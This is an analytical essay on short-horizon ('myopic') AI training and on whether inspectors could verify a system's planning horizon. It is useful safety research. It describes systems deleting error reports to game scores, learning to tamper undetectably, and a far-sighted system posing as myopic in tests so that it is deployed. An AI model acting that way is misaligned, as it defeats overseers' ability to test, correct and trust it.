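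An agent's starting ability matters when the reward comes only at the end of a task. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, each with ten possible actions, only one of them right. An agent that chooses at random will essentially never finish, so the reward can't teach it anything. An agent that already chooses correctly 80% of the time will finish about once in 87 attempts, which gives training some successes to reinforce.

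The essay *LLMs as a planning overhang* concludes from this that language models that only give advice may not threaten anyone's survival, but they build up a stock of planning ability that will speed up agents when those arrive. The essay therefore considers speeding up research on agents and slowing work on tool-like planners, so that powerful agents appear before the stock grows too large. This strategy would make sense only if people are sure to build such agents anyway. It also gives up whatever people could learn from the safer systems in the meantime.

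Short-horizon training probably doesn't teach everything a far-sighted system needs. Zhu and colleagues found that whole-task training mainly taught their models to persist and to recover from mistakes, so some of the skill needed for long tasks may come only from training with a long horizon. An agent trained with MONA may also lack strategies that its overseer never understood well enough to approve. Someone who retrained the agent to be far-sighted would have to supply the missing skills and strategies, but could keep the rest.

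### Why somebody would lengthen the horizon

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern makes the best-known case that people will not settle for restricted systems. The essay compares tool AIs, which supply information for people to act on, with agent AIs, which act for themselves. Gwern expects agents to be both more economically valuable and more intelligent than tools.

The economic argument starts from Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts take up more of the total time. If a person who checks an algorithm's trades accounts for half the delay, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the speed. Checking can also become less useful as systems improve. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By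 around 2007, Gwern writes, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

Gwern adds that customers want results. An investor, for example, wants to make money, not just get excellent advice about a share price that will last a few microseconds. Gwern also cites the example of YouTube, which moved from predicting the next video a user would watch to using reinforcement learning. Laws, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters may slow such changes, but Gwern expects the pressure to continue.

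The argument about intelligence is that a system learns better if it can act, because it can choose which data to study, how long to think about a problem and which experiment to run next. An agent can also choose only to answer questions, so in principle it should never do worse than a tool. Gwern notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful, and a planning horizon long enough to include the benefits of exploration.

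However, Gwern's essay is about whether a system acts, and a system that acts can still be short-sighted. MONA's overseer judges actions during training, when there is time for slow, careful work. Once trained, the agent could trade at full speed without waiting for anyone, so Amdahl's law applies more to its training than to its use. Many of the useful actions Gwern lists also bring their benefits almost immediately. For example, a network that decides which part of an image to examine doesn't need to plan a month ahead.

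The case for a longer horizon therefore rests mostly on exploration and on customers' wish for results. An agent that explores gives up some reward now to learn things that may help it later, so a short-sighted agent has a reason to explore only if the overseer rewards it for doing so. Farquhar and colleagues also say that, as a rule of thumb, a longer horizon makes a system more powerful. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a 2025 book on AI risk, says that AI companies are already trying to build agents because their users want them and building them makes business sense. A company that expects its competitors to build agents has little reason to hold back alone.

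### A short-sighted model in a loop

A user who can't retrain a model can still put it in a scaffold. Suppose the scaffold stores the goal of making a company the market leader within ten years. It repeatedly sends the model this goal and the notes so far, prompts it for the next step, carries out that step and adds the result to the notes. The model may optimize only for answering each prompt well, but the system as a whole pursues a ten-year goal.

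Turning a tool AI into an agent takes very little engineering. Gwern quotes Holden Karnofsky, who argued in the early 2010s that tool AI could be both useful and safe. Karnofsky described a tool as software with two instructions, to calculate which action would best achieve some aim, then to summarise the calculation for the user. An agent has the same first instruction, but its second is to carry out the action. Karnofsky found it reassuring that programmers could keep the two steps separate. But because the steps are separate, anyone can turn the tool into an agent by replacing the second one.

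A short-sighted model run in a loop would probably be less capable than a system trained for long tasks. If the model gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects a mistake, it has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error and less than a 1% chance of completing 500. To do better, it would need to recover from its mistakes, an ability that training on whole tasks seems to improve. The loop's goal is also stored in a file that people can read and change, and a model whose goals extend only to its current answer has no incentive to protect that file, so the main danger is the person who wrote the goal.

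### Retraining published weights

A company that runs a model on its own computers can cut off a user who builds such a loop. It loses that power if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers in the network that training adjusts. Anyone with enough computing power can then continue the training with whatever planning horizon they like.

Keeping the weights private helps only until someone else publishes an equally capable model. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) estimated this delay by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched the score of the current best open-weight model. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 on an index that combines many tests. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out in November. The best American open-weight model, Amazon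 Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Other estimates are longer. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average gap of four months since January 2026. An earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, put it at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. This may be because developers can tune their models to tests they can see, in which case the private tests give the better estimate. Raschka also notes that AI companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

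These figures suggest that if the leading companies trained only short-sighted systems and kept the weights private, others could start from a comparably capable model within three to ten months. They would still need computing power, suitable tasks and skilled engineers to train it over a long horizon, and none of the estimates covers that work. If a leading company published the weights of its short-sighted model, others could start that training immediately.

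### When a system builds a far-sighted one

A short-sighted system could also produce a far-sighted one without anybody intending it. The essay *Tools want to become agents* gives the example of asking a tool AI for the best plan to achieve a goal with its owner's resources. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be more capable than anything else the owner has, so the best plan may be to let the AI carry out the work as an agent. The tool could recommend this without wanting to become an agent, because the plan is a good answer to the question.

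Something similar could happen in ordinary programming. Suppose an engineer asks a short-sighted coding model to make a customer-service agent solve more cases. The model suggests counting rewards over the whole conversation, then over all of a customer's conversations that year. Each change improves the results, and the engineer approves it. A coding model that doesn't plan a year ahead has then helped to build an agent that might.

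An overseer could refuse to approve any step that creates another system with a goal of its own. Filan doubted that an overseer could apply such a rule reliably, because even asking a friend for a favour sets up something that pursues a goal. A narrower rule against training AI models or writing scaffolds for them would be easier to apply, but it would also rule out much of the work that AI companies most want coding models to do, including the safety research that Carlsmith hopes short-sighted systems will do.

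### Whether this is special to horizons

Much of this objection applies to other safety methods too. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* argues that anyone who knew how to build an aligned general AI, one with the goals its developers intended, could probably use the same methods to build a misaligned one. Since other approaches seem to carry the same danger, it is hardly a reason to stop studying tool AI in particular. By the same reasoning, the fact that someone could build a system without horizon limits is not enough reason to reject them.

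The methods differ in who would want to remove them, though. Someone who gives an aligned system harmful goals usually means to do harm or is very careless, but someone who lengthens a system's horizon may only want a better product. A horizon limit is like a speed limiter on a lorry, which a driver might want to remove because it slows every trip. Good goals are more like brakes, which few drivers would want to remove.

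Making a system plan further ahead may be fairly safe if its goals are good, but it removes the main protection if developers limited the horizon because nobody could check those goals. The limit therefore seems unusually tempting to remove, as well as easy, and a developer who relies on it needs other safeguards in place before anyone removes it.

### People with short-sighted tools

Containing every system might be unnecessary if people with short-sighted tools could compete with far-sighted systems. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, argue that they could. They think the relevant contest is between a far-sighted AI and humans aided by short-term AI systems, rather than between AI and unaided humans, as people often imagine. They picture two companies, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI.

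They mainly argue that intelligence has diminishing returns in long-term planning, because the real world contains many people and organisations that react to one another, which makes it chaotic. Beyond some point, even a very capable planner can't predict events better than a simple rule of thumb. They expect AI's greatest advantages to be in work that people can evaluate on its own merits, such as software or bridge design, and short-sighted systems can do that kind of work.

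An AI adviser, as Barak and Edelman describe it, has to explain how each decision would improve something people understand, such as market share. An AI chief executive might follow a strategy with no short explanation, like a queen sacrifice in chess that makes sense only after someone works through an enormous number of replies. People would have to follow the strategy blindly, and they would gain nothing if they stopped halfway. Barak and Edelman see little or no evidence that such strategies work outside games.

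Barak and Edelman also cite data on Swedish men who took the army's entrance tests. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees had an average cognitive score of 6.7, compared with 7.4 for doctors, but earned about three times as much. They take this as a sign that jobs with long horizons depend less on cognitive ability. A commenter on the essay found this unconvincing because chief executives need many kinds of ability and a great deal of experience, and companies do not always choose the best person. High pay could even suggest that companies place great value on small differences in executives' ability.

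Another weakness of the argument from chaos is that it concerns how far ahead a system can predict, not how far ahead its goals reach. A system may have goals for the next decade even if it can't predict what will happen in it. Uncertainty also gives it more reason to gather money and computing power, which are useful in most possible futures. It would not need a brilliant ten-year strategy if it could stay useful, avoid suspicion and wait for an opportunity.

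Barak and Edelman wrote that reinforcement learning had had very limited success outside games and other simple settings. Developers now use it to train agents for long software tasks. The earlier lack of success is therefore no longer evidence that AI systems can't plan a company's next ten years, though the recent success doesn't show that they can.

The same commenter agreed that short-term work would probably suit AI systems best, but expected long-term goals to arise even if nobody wanted long-range planning. Suppose a company scores a coding system on how well its software runs in the first hour after release, and the system learns to delete error reports. The company discovers this weeks later from customers' complaints and trains the system against such behaviour. This training might teach the system not to tamper, but it might instead make the system far-sighted by teaching it to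 tamper only in ways that nobody will discover later.

Selection could have the same effect. If 5% of a company's systems have long-term goals and behave well to avoid discovery, while the other 95% tamper whenever they would benefit, removing every system caught tampering would leave mostly the far-sighted ones. Another participant replied that tampering would hurt companies' profits, so they would have good reason to fix the cause. That reason is stronger if the companies themselves bear most of the cost and can tell a real fix from one that only hides the problem.

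Short-sighted systems could still help with defence. Barak and Edelman suggest using them to produce far more formally verified software, which comes with a mathematical proof that certain kinds of attack can't succeed. This would protect against human criminals as well as AI systems. The work also suits systems that people don't fully trust, because a computer can check a proof regardless of what the system that wrote it was trying to do. People would still have to make sure that the proof covered the right property.

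Other defensive work is harder to check. The commenter worried that people would come to depend on AI systems to contain other AI systems, and that the defenders might join the attackers if the defenders' goals were also wrong. Lindner is more hopeful about research and thinks systems trained with MONA could automate work on alignment. Such research could also help with far-sighted systems if it is finished before others build them. If the estimates for open-weight models are right, researchers might have less than a year to do it.

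### Legal limits on far-sighted agents

A law could give everyone the same reason not to lengthen the horizon. In April 2024 Michael Cohen, one of BoMAI's designers, proposed one in the journal *Science* with Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell. It concerns "long-term planning agents", which are roughly systems designed to prefer the plan they expect to best serve a goal over a long period. They argued that testing is unlikely to reveal the dangerous tendencies of a sufficiently capable long-term planning agent, because the agent has an incentive to deceive its testers. They concluded that developers should not be allowed to build such agents and governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them.

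The controls on resources address the same-tools objection. If knowledge carries over from short-sighted training, a capable short-sighted model is one of the resources for building a far-sighted agent. If only the finished agent were banned, anyone who has such a model could build the agent with one more training run. But controlling every model that could serve as a starting point would affect a large part of the industry, including companies that don't want to build such an agent.

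Any such law has to define "long-term" and "sufficiently capable." A limit on the number of steps over which training passes back reward would be simple to write, but a developer could get around it by making each step longer or by having the overseer wait for results before giving approval. A limit on the system's goal horizon would address the danger more directly, but a regulator could not read that horizon from the code. A company could also sell a model that meets every requirement and leave its customers to add a ten-year goal through a scaffold.

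The capability threshold is no easier to set. Maier and colleagues argue for limiting how strongly developers optimise general-purpose AI, because nobody can tell in advance when further optimisation will turn a system against its developers' intentions. A regulator would face the same uncertainty with planning agents. A low threshold would ban useful products, and a high one might not apply until someone had already built a dangerous agent.

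National laws would also not cover models published abroad. The best open-weight model in Raschka's comparison is Chinese and about three months ahead of the best American one, so an American ban on publishing such models would not remove the most capable model that developers could build on. An international agreement might, but each country would want to know that the others were complying, and inspectors would need a way to tell how far ahead a system plans.

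## How a limit on horizons could be checked

Before inspectors can check that an AI system is myopic, they have to settle what the claim means. A company that sells an agent for ordering hospital supplies, and advertises its short horizon, could be making any of four claims:

- *Training*: no action received credit for anything that happened after its own step.
- *Behaviour*: the agent takes a smaller benefit now over a larger one later whenever it has the choice.
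- *Goals*: the agent gives no weight to results beyond the present step.
- *Deployment*: the agent, together with its scaffold, memory and permissions, doesn't carry out plans that last longer than, say, a day.

Each claim can be true while the others are false. An agent trained on one-step rewards may still have goals for the next year. An agent whose goals cover only the present step may carry out a year-long plan stored in its scaffold. Containment depends mostly on goals and deployment, but training and behaviour are easier to examine.

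### Training records

The company knows how it trained its agent, so an inspector can start with the training process. The inspector would need the code that calculates credit, the discount factor, any cut-off, the rule that divides work into steps, and the logged rewards. The inspector could test the code as well as read it, by taking a logged episode, raising the reward at step 9 by 1, and recalculating the credit for the action at step 3. That credit would stay the same if the code used one-step credit, but would rise by 0.9⁶, or about 0.53, if it used a discount factor of 0.9 and no cut-off.

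The inspector also needs evidence that the records belong to the system on sale. The inspector could start from a saved copy of the network, rerun a short stretch of training and compare the result with the next saved copy. The match would be only approximate, because training on many chips isn't exactly repeatable. Farquhar and colleagues mention this as a source of variation in their MONA experiments.

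Approval is harder to check. In the training code, an approval score is a number attached to a step, and the code doesn't show whether the overseer judged the action in advance or waited a month to see how it turned out. Farquhar and colleagues say that developers may not separate approval from the immediate reward at all. They add that several existing automatic methods of scoring steps break their rule against using observed consequences. A typical method completes the task several times from a given step and scores the step by the share of attempts that succeed. The code can then show a horizon of one step while the score for every step contains information about outcomes, much as in the loan experiment with outcome-based approval.

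The inspector would therefore need to know when the overseer gave each approval and what the overseer could see at the time. Even this may not be enough if a model gives the approval. The supply company might use a model that scores each order immediately, but retrain it every month on data about which past orders saved money. No order's score would depend on its own outcome, but over several months the agent would learn to do whatever had saved money, including tricks that nobody understood.

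Earlier stages of training can also defeat the check. If a model learned from whole-task rewards before its one-step training began, records of only the last stage would be misleading. Long-range influence can also enter through training that only predicts the next token. *Steering Behaviour* (Murphy and Megan, 2022), an early attempt to test language models for short-sightedness, describes how OpenAI had trained most of the chat models used in the study. The models learned to imitate human-written demonstrations and model-written samples that people had rated 7 out of 7. The training worked one token at a time, but it favoured opening words that led to good endings because people had rated each sample as a whole. The same would happen if a developer trained a model on transcripts from a far-sighted agent.

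A company that builds on another developer's published weights may have no records of the earlier training stages. If it trains several versions and keeps the best, the inspector needs to know how it chose, because selection among agents was enough to reward far-sighted behaviour in the hidden-incentives experiments.

Complete records would establish only the optimisation horizon, and the goal horizon could be longer. Farquhar and colleagues note that if developers succeed in giving a model a lasting character, the model may pursue reward hacks that its reinforcement learning never encouraged.

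### A smaller reward now or a larger one later

The obvious behavioural test is to offer the system a choice between a gain now and a larger one later. Murphy and Megan used a less direct test to find out whether chat models consider anything beyond the next token. They told each model to choose at random between two answers, marked A and B, one friendly and the other full of profanity and false claims. They measured the probability the model gave to each letter. Since the letters themselves are harmless, Murphy and Megan expected a model that considered only the next token to give both about the same probability.

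Across 1,088 prompts, three of the four chat models tended to avoid the letter that led to the offensive answer. The GPT-3 models they were built on showed almost no preference, and the chat models showed very little when both answers were friendly or both offensive. But Murphy and Megan later realised that a myopic model could behave the same way. It might treat a letter as bad because the letter is next to offensive text in the prompt, without anticipating that it would have to write that text.

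A planned follow-up would compare prompts where the letter that leads to an offensive reply is a complete answer with prompts where the model would have to repeat the whole text. Stronger avoidance of the letter in the second case would count as evidence of far-sightedness. That evidence would still be open to doubt, because a pure next-token predictor will also avoid the letter if the prompt describes an assistant that never gives offence, since the letter is less likely in such a text. Training a model to be inoffensive could have the same effect.

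Newer tests, borrowed from economics, ask models to choose between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later. The results conflict. *LLM economicus?* (2024) found that every language model it tested discounted the future more steeply than people do, for sums of up to $1,000 and delays of one month to 50 years. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, measured discount rates three to eight times lower than people's. In the formula used for such tests, a sum x after a delay of d days is worth x/(1 + kd) now. A payment of $100 in 100 days is therefore worth about $43 now at the human rate of about 0.013 for k, and about $67 at 0.005, just above the rates in the 2026 paper.

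The two studies used different models and questions, so both results could be right. A more serious problem for an inspector is that many models don't seem to have a stable discount rate to measure. A model with consistent preferences should become more willing to wait as the premium for waiting rises, and less willing as the delay grows. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most of the models it tested didn't show this pattern.

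Rios-Sialer and colleagues found something similar when they offered Qwen3-4B, a small open model, a choice between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. When the question set a deadline between one and five years away, only the smaller sum could arrive in time. The model still chose the larger sum about half the time, and its choice depended largely on the order of the options. Among the 30 models they tried, only commercial ones such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly at least 95% of the time. An inspector who asked the small model only a few of these questions might mistake its habit of picking the option in one position for far-sightedness.

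The prompt can also matter more than the reward. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) adapted the marshmallow test, in which psychologists offer a child one treat now or two later. The agents, all running on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, could eat at any simulated minute for a reward of 1 or wait about 20 minutes for a reward of 2. Over 19,200 runs, 76% waited until the end. But in any given minute, the odds of eating were about 66 times higher for agents whose prompt described them as children than for those described as adults. When the prompt mentioned neither age nor a taste for sweets, almost all agents waited.

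Other prompts have a similar effect. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) found in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* that models trained to reason chose later rewards when the prompt emphasised the future. They propose measuring how far a prompt can shift a model's choices. This would be useful to an inspector, because an agent that is myopic under its manufacturer's prompt may not be myopic under a customer's prompt.

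The choices models make in questionnaires may also predict little about how they act as agents. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) gave three open models 15 choice tests and three games about shared resources, each lasting up to five rounds. The preferences they estimated from the choice tests didn't consistently predict play in the games, but a statistical description of a model's play in one game did help predict its play in the others.

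A test of an agent's planning horizon should probably use work that resembles its job and rewards it might care about. A model that chooses $20 today over $50 next month receives no money either way, so its choice may not show how it weighs real rewards. The test must also let an action in one episode change the reward in the next, because strictly separate episodes would hide any concern for later ones.

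### Why the same choices fit different horizons

Even consistent choices don't reveal an agent's horizon. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.5 can take a reward of 1 now or wait one step for a reward of 3. It values the options at 1 and 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it waits. A fully myopic agent, with a discount factor of 0, would make the same choice if it got an immediate utility of 1 from taking the first reward and 1.5 from waiting.

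The same construction works for much longer problems. We can calculate the total value that a far-sighted agent assigns to each action in each situation, then give those totals to a myopic agent as immediate utilities. Ngo's formula converts in the other direction, from short-sighted approval to far-sighted reward.

An inspector sees only some of the situations that two such agents could face, and the agents can choose differently in the others. If the later reward falls from 3 to 1.8, the far-sighted agent values it at 0.9 and takes the immediate reward of 1, while a myopic agent that simply likes waiting still waits. The inspector needs to know which kind an agent is to predict what it will do when the rewards change. The distinction would hardly matter if the two agents chose alike in every possible situation, because they would then be equally dangerous.

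Economists face this problem when they try to infer from people's purchases how much they care about the future. Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, start from a known result about agents whose choices affect their later options. Without further restrictions, any discount factor from 0 up to, but not including, 1 is consistent with the observed choices, because for each factor some set of utilities would produce exactly those choices. Economists often assume a plausible value such as 0.95, but an inspector can't do that because the discount factor is what the inspector is trying to determine.

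### Changing the future while the present stays the same

An inspector can learn more by changing an action's later effects while keeping its immediate effects the same. Abbring and Daljord give the example of an American drug-insurance plan. Patients paid 25% of their drug costs until the year's total reached $2,510, then the full price up to $5,726. A myopic patient would cut back only after reaching $2,510, while a far-sighted patient would cut back as the total approached that amount. The comparison assumes that a given drug is worth the same to the patient whether the total is $2,000 or $2,400.

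A similar test would let a coding agent write notes at the end of each session. In half the sessions, the inspector would tell the agent that its next session will receive the notes, and in the other half that the system will delete them. If the agent writes notes equally often in both cases, this is evidence that it is myopic, provided that the notes would have been useful. Otherwise, even a far-sighted agent would have no reason to write notes more often when they will be kept.

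A response would be evidence against myopia, but its size alone wouldn't give the discount factor. Suppose the agent writes notes 60% of the time when the next session will get them and 50% when it won't. In the simplest version of Abbring and Daljord's model, the logarithm of the odds rises by about 0.41, which equals the discount factor times the extra value of the notes to the next session. The discount factor is then about 0.81 if the extra value is 0.5, or about 0.41 if it is 1.

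In more complicated cases, the extra value itself depends on how much the agent cares about still later sessions, so the equation can have more than one solution. Abbring and Daljord construct an example in which discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 both fit the same data. A reward ten steps away keeps about 60% of its value at 0.95 but only about 0.002% at 0.34. Their method also assumes that the random part of people's choices follows a known pattern. They cite earlier work showing that, without such an assumption, any discount factor between 0 and 1 can again fit the data.

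MONA creates its own difficulty because it deliberately makes present reward depend on expected later results. An overseer would approve of notes that the next session will use, so an agent that cares only about approval would write more of them, and the inspector would wrongly conclude that it cares about the next session. To avoid this mistake, the inspector would have to change what happens later without changing the approval. For example, the inspector could let the agent see that the system will keep the notes while the overseer believes the system will delete them. The agent would also have to know what the overseer believes.

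An agent might also treat the present as special and then discount very little, which would complicate the check. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, describe such preferences with two numbers, one that reduces the value of everything after the present and one that applies again at each further step. Their method estimates the product of the two numbers well but is poor at estimating each one separately.

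An inspector who tests only short delays could pass an agent that would give up a great deal for lasting control. For example, an agent might multiply the value of all future rewards by 0.1 and also discount them by a factor of 0.999 per step. If offered 1 now or 5 at the next step, it would value the later reward at about 0.5 and take the 1. An agent with an ordinary discount factor of 0.1 would do the same. But if each were offered 1 per step for the next thousand steps, the ordinary agent would value this at about 0.11 and the other at about 63.

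Abbring and colleagues suggest looking for people who willingly restrict their later choices, for example by locking up savings to avoid spending them. An inspector could similarly offer an AI system the option to fix one of its future decisions in advance, at a small loss and with no immediate benefit. A system that optimized only for the present step would have no reason to accept.

### Assumptions from inverse reinforcement learning

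Computer scientists study the same problem under the name inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring an agent's reward from its behaviour. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that many rewards can explain a single agent's behaviour. But if two agents share a reward and discount the future at different, known rates, an observer can often recover the reward up to a constant. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) covers the harder case in which those rates are also unknown, though it still assumes that all the agents share one reward.

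A developer could try to meet this assumption by training several copies of a network on the same reward with different horizons. But the copies might still learn different goals, which is the possibility the inspector is trying to rule out. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) points out that most work in the field also assumes that value shrinks by the same factor at every step, which isn't true of a hard cut-off.

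A model that contributes little to a shared fund may care little about others, discount future benefits or fail to plan ahead. Abels and colleagues try to separate these explanations by estimating them together, along with random mistakes and a habit of repeating the last action. They warn that the explanations can trade off against one another. In their model, full planning with a discount factor of 0 gives exactly the same values as planning only one step ahead. Distinguishing heavy discounting from short planning is important for safety because an agent that doesn't care about the future should stay that way when it gets better at planning, while one that merely fails to foresee results may start pursuing them.

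### Systems that recognise a test

All these tests assume that the system treats the choice as real. A far-sighted system that recognises a test may infer that its developers want it to look myopic and that passing will lead to deployment.

Suppose the system must again choose between 1 now and 3 at the next step, and it expects that taking the 1 will lead to deployment 20 steps later, which it values at 100. With a discount factor of 0.5, waiting is worth 1.5 and taking the 1 is worth barely more than 1, so the system waits and fails the test. A much more far-sighted system, with a discount factor of 0.99, values waiting at about 3 and taking the 1 at about 83, so it takes the 1 and passes.

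An inspector can make tests harder for the system to recognize by hiding them in ordinary work, or can compare the system's behavior with and without apparent monitoring. Neither method is reliable against a system good at detecting small differences between tests and real use. A far-sighted choice by such a system is much stronger evidence about its horizon than a short-sighted one, because a system hiding a long horizon would also make short-sighted choices in tests.

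### Looking inside the network

Evan Hubinger suggests examining how a system reaches its decisions. In a reply to a reader of *Open Problems with Myopia*, he wrote that producing myopia by rewarding myopic behaviour would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, unless researchers understood much better what their training methods favour. He expected that developers would have to reward networks for the right internal mechanisms instead. That would avoid the problem of telling apart two networks that make the same choices, since their internal mechanisms can still differ.

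An inspector would need to find out how a network uses its predictions of distant results, not only whether it makes them, because a MONA-trained network may have to predict those results to work out what its overseer will approve. In principle, researchers could test this by changing the network's internal estimate of approval while leaving its prediction of the distant result alone. If its choices changed to match the new estimate, that would suggest a short goal horizon. The test would require researchers to find both representations and change one without affecting the other.

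Rios-Sialer and colleagues took a smaller step in this direction with Qwen3-4B. They used several methods to find the parts of the network involved in choosing between short-term and long-term options, and all pointed to the upper half of its 36 layers. A simple classifier that read the internal activity at layer 26 was 99.2% accurate. Adding a signal to the model's activity also changed its choices. A strong signal at layer 22 raised the odds of the long-term option about 3.4-fold compared with no signal and made the model's open-ended answers more strategic, but a slightly stronger signal made its writing worse.

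A network can contain accurate information about the future that hardly affects what it does. The signal had little effect at layer 26, where the classifier worked best, so an inspector who relied on the most accurate reading would have been looking at a layer with little influence on the choice. The same region also carried clear information about the reliability of a chain of reasoning, which is unrelated. The model represented time horizons in an orderly way, from seconds to centuries, but ignored deadlines in the investment questions.

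Rios-Sialer and colleagues studied in detail how one small model chooses between hypothetical sums of money. They leave larger models, models that reason before answering, and agents that act over many turns for future work.

They suggest that developers could eventually monitor such representations while a model is running and intervene if these drift. Showing that a system has no far-sighted goals would be harder than monitoring a known representation, because the inspector would have to rule out goals stored in forms that nobody has learned to read.

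### The system as people use it

Even if inspectors could read a network's goals, they would still have to examine the software around it, because this scaffold can give the network more foresight without changing it. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) argues that language-model agents that reason one step at a time tend to choose what looks best immediately, so their early actions don't account for delayed consequences. Its proposed method, FLARE, makes the model look ahead, estimate the reward of later outcomes and use those estimates to choose its first action. With FLARE, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model often did better than GPT-4o using step-by-step reasoning. An inspector who tested only the Llama model would have underestimated how far ahead the whole system could plan.

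An inspector could test the role of memory by erasing an agent's stored notes halfway through a long job and seeing whether it returns to the same plan. If it doesn't, the plan was probably in the notes. If it does, the plan could be in the network, or the agent could have picked it up again from emails, calendar entries or code comments. The inspector would also need to know which tools the agent can use, how long it can run, and who can change its standing instructions. A customer who changes those instructions after the inspection could invalidate the results.

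People can also monitor an agent while it runs. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues call this the most mature way to enforce safety rules in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a review of 38 studies, but its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons. Blocking unsafe actions also may not lead the agent to complete its task safely. In one study of agents that used tools to carry out transactions, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes.

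A rule such as "no plans longer than a day" would also need a precise definition before a computer could enforce it. Dantas and colleagues report that on one test of translating ordinary instructions into a formal planning language, language models got the meaning right only 25–34% of the time. They rate the certainty of most of the field's main findings as very low, because each rests on one or two narrow studies.

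A system tested before release still needs to be monitored in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a long-running model failed in ways the company's existing evaluations had missed.

### What an inspector could certify

Most of these checks are better at disproving a claim of myopia than at confirming it. A single log that shows credit passing back from step 9 to step 3 disproves a claim of one-step training, but clean logs from other stages can't confirm the claim if one stage's records are missing.

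| Evidence | What it can certify | What it cannot certify |
|---|---|---|
| Training records | Which later rewards and outcomes could affect an action's credit, in the stages on record | What the network learned to want |
| Behavioural tests | How the system chose under the prompts and stakes in the test | Its horizon under other conditions, or if it recognised the test |
| Internal inspection | That a particular representation affects particular choices | That the network has no other far-sighted goal |
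| Deployment checks | The memory, permissions and running time on the day of the inspection | What the system will do after someone changes them |

With current tools, an inspector could reasonably certify that a company trained an agent from scratch with one-step credit, that overseers gave every approval without seeing outcomes, and that the agent runs with no lasting memory and few permissions. A legal threshold could be based on those facts. The inspector could not certify that the agent doesn't care about the future, so it should have only the permissions that people would accept if it did care.
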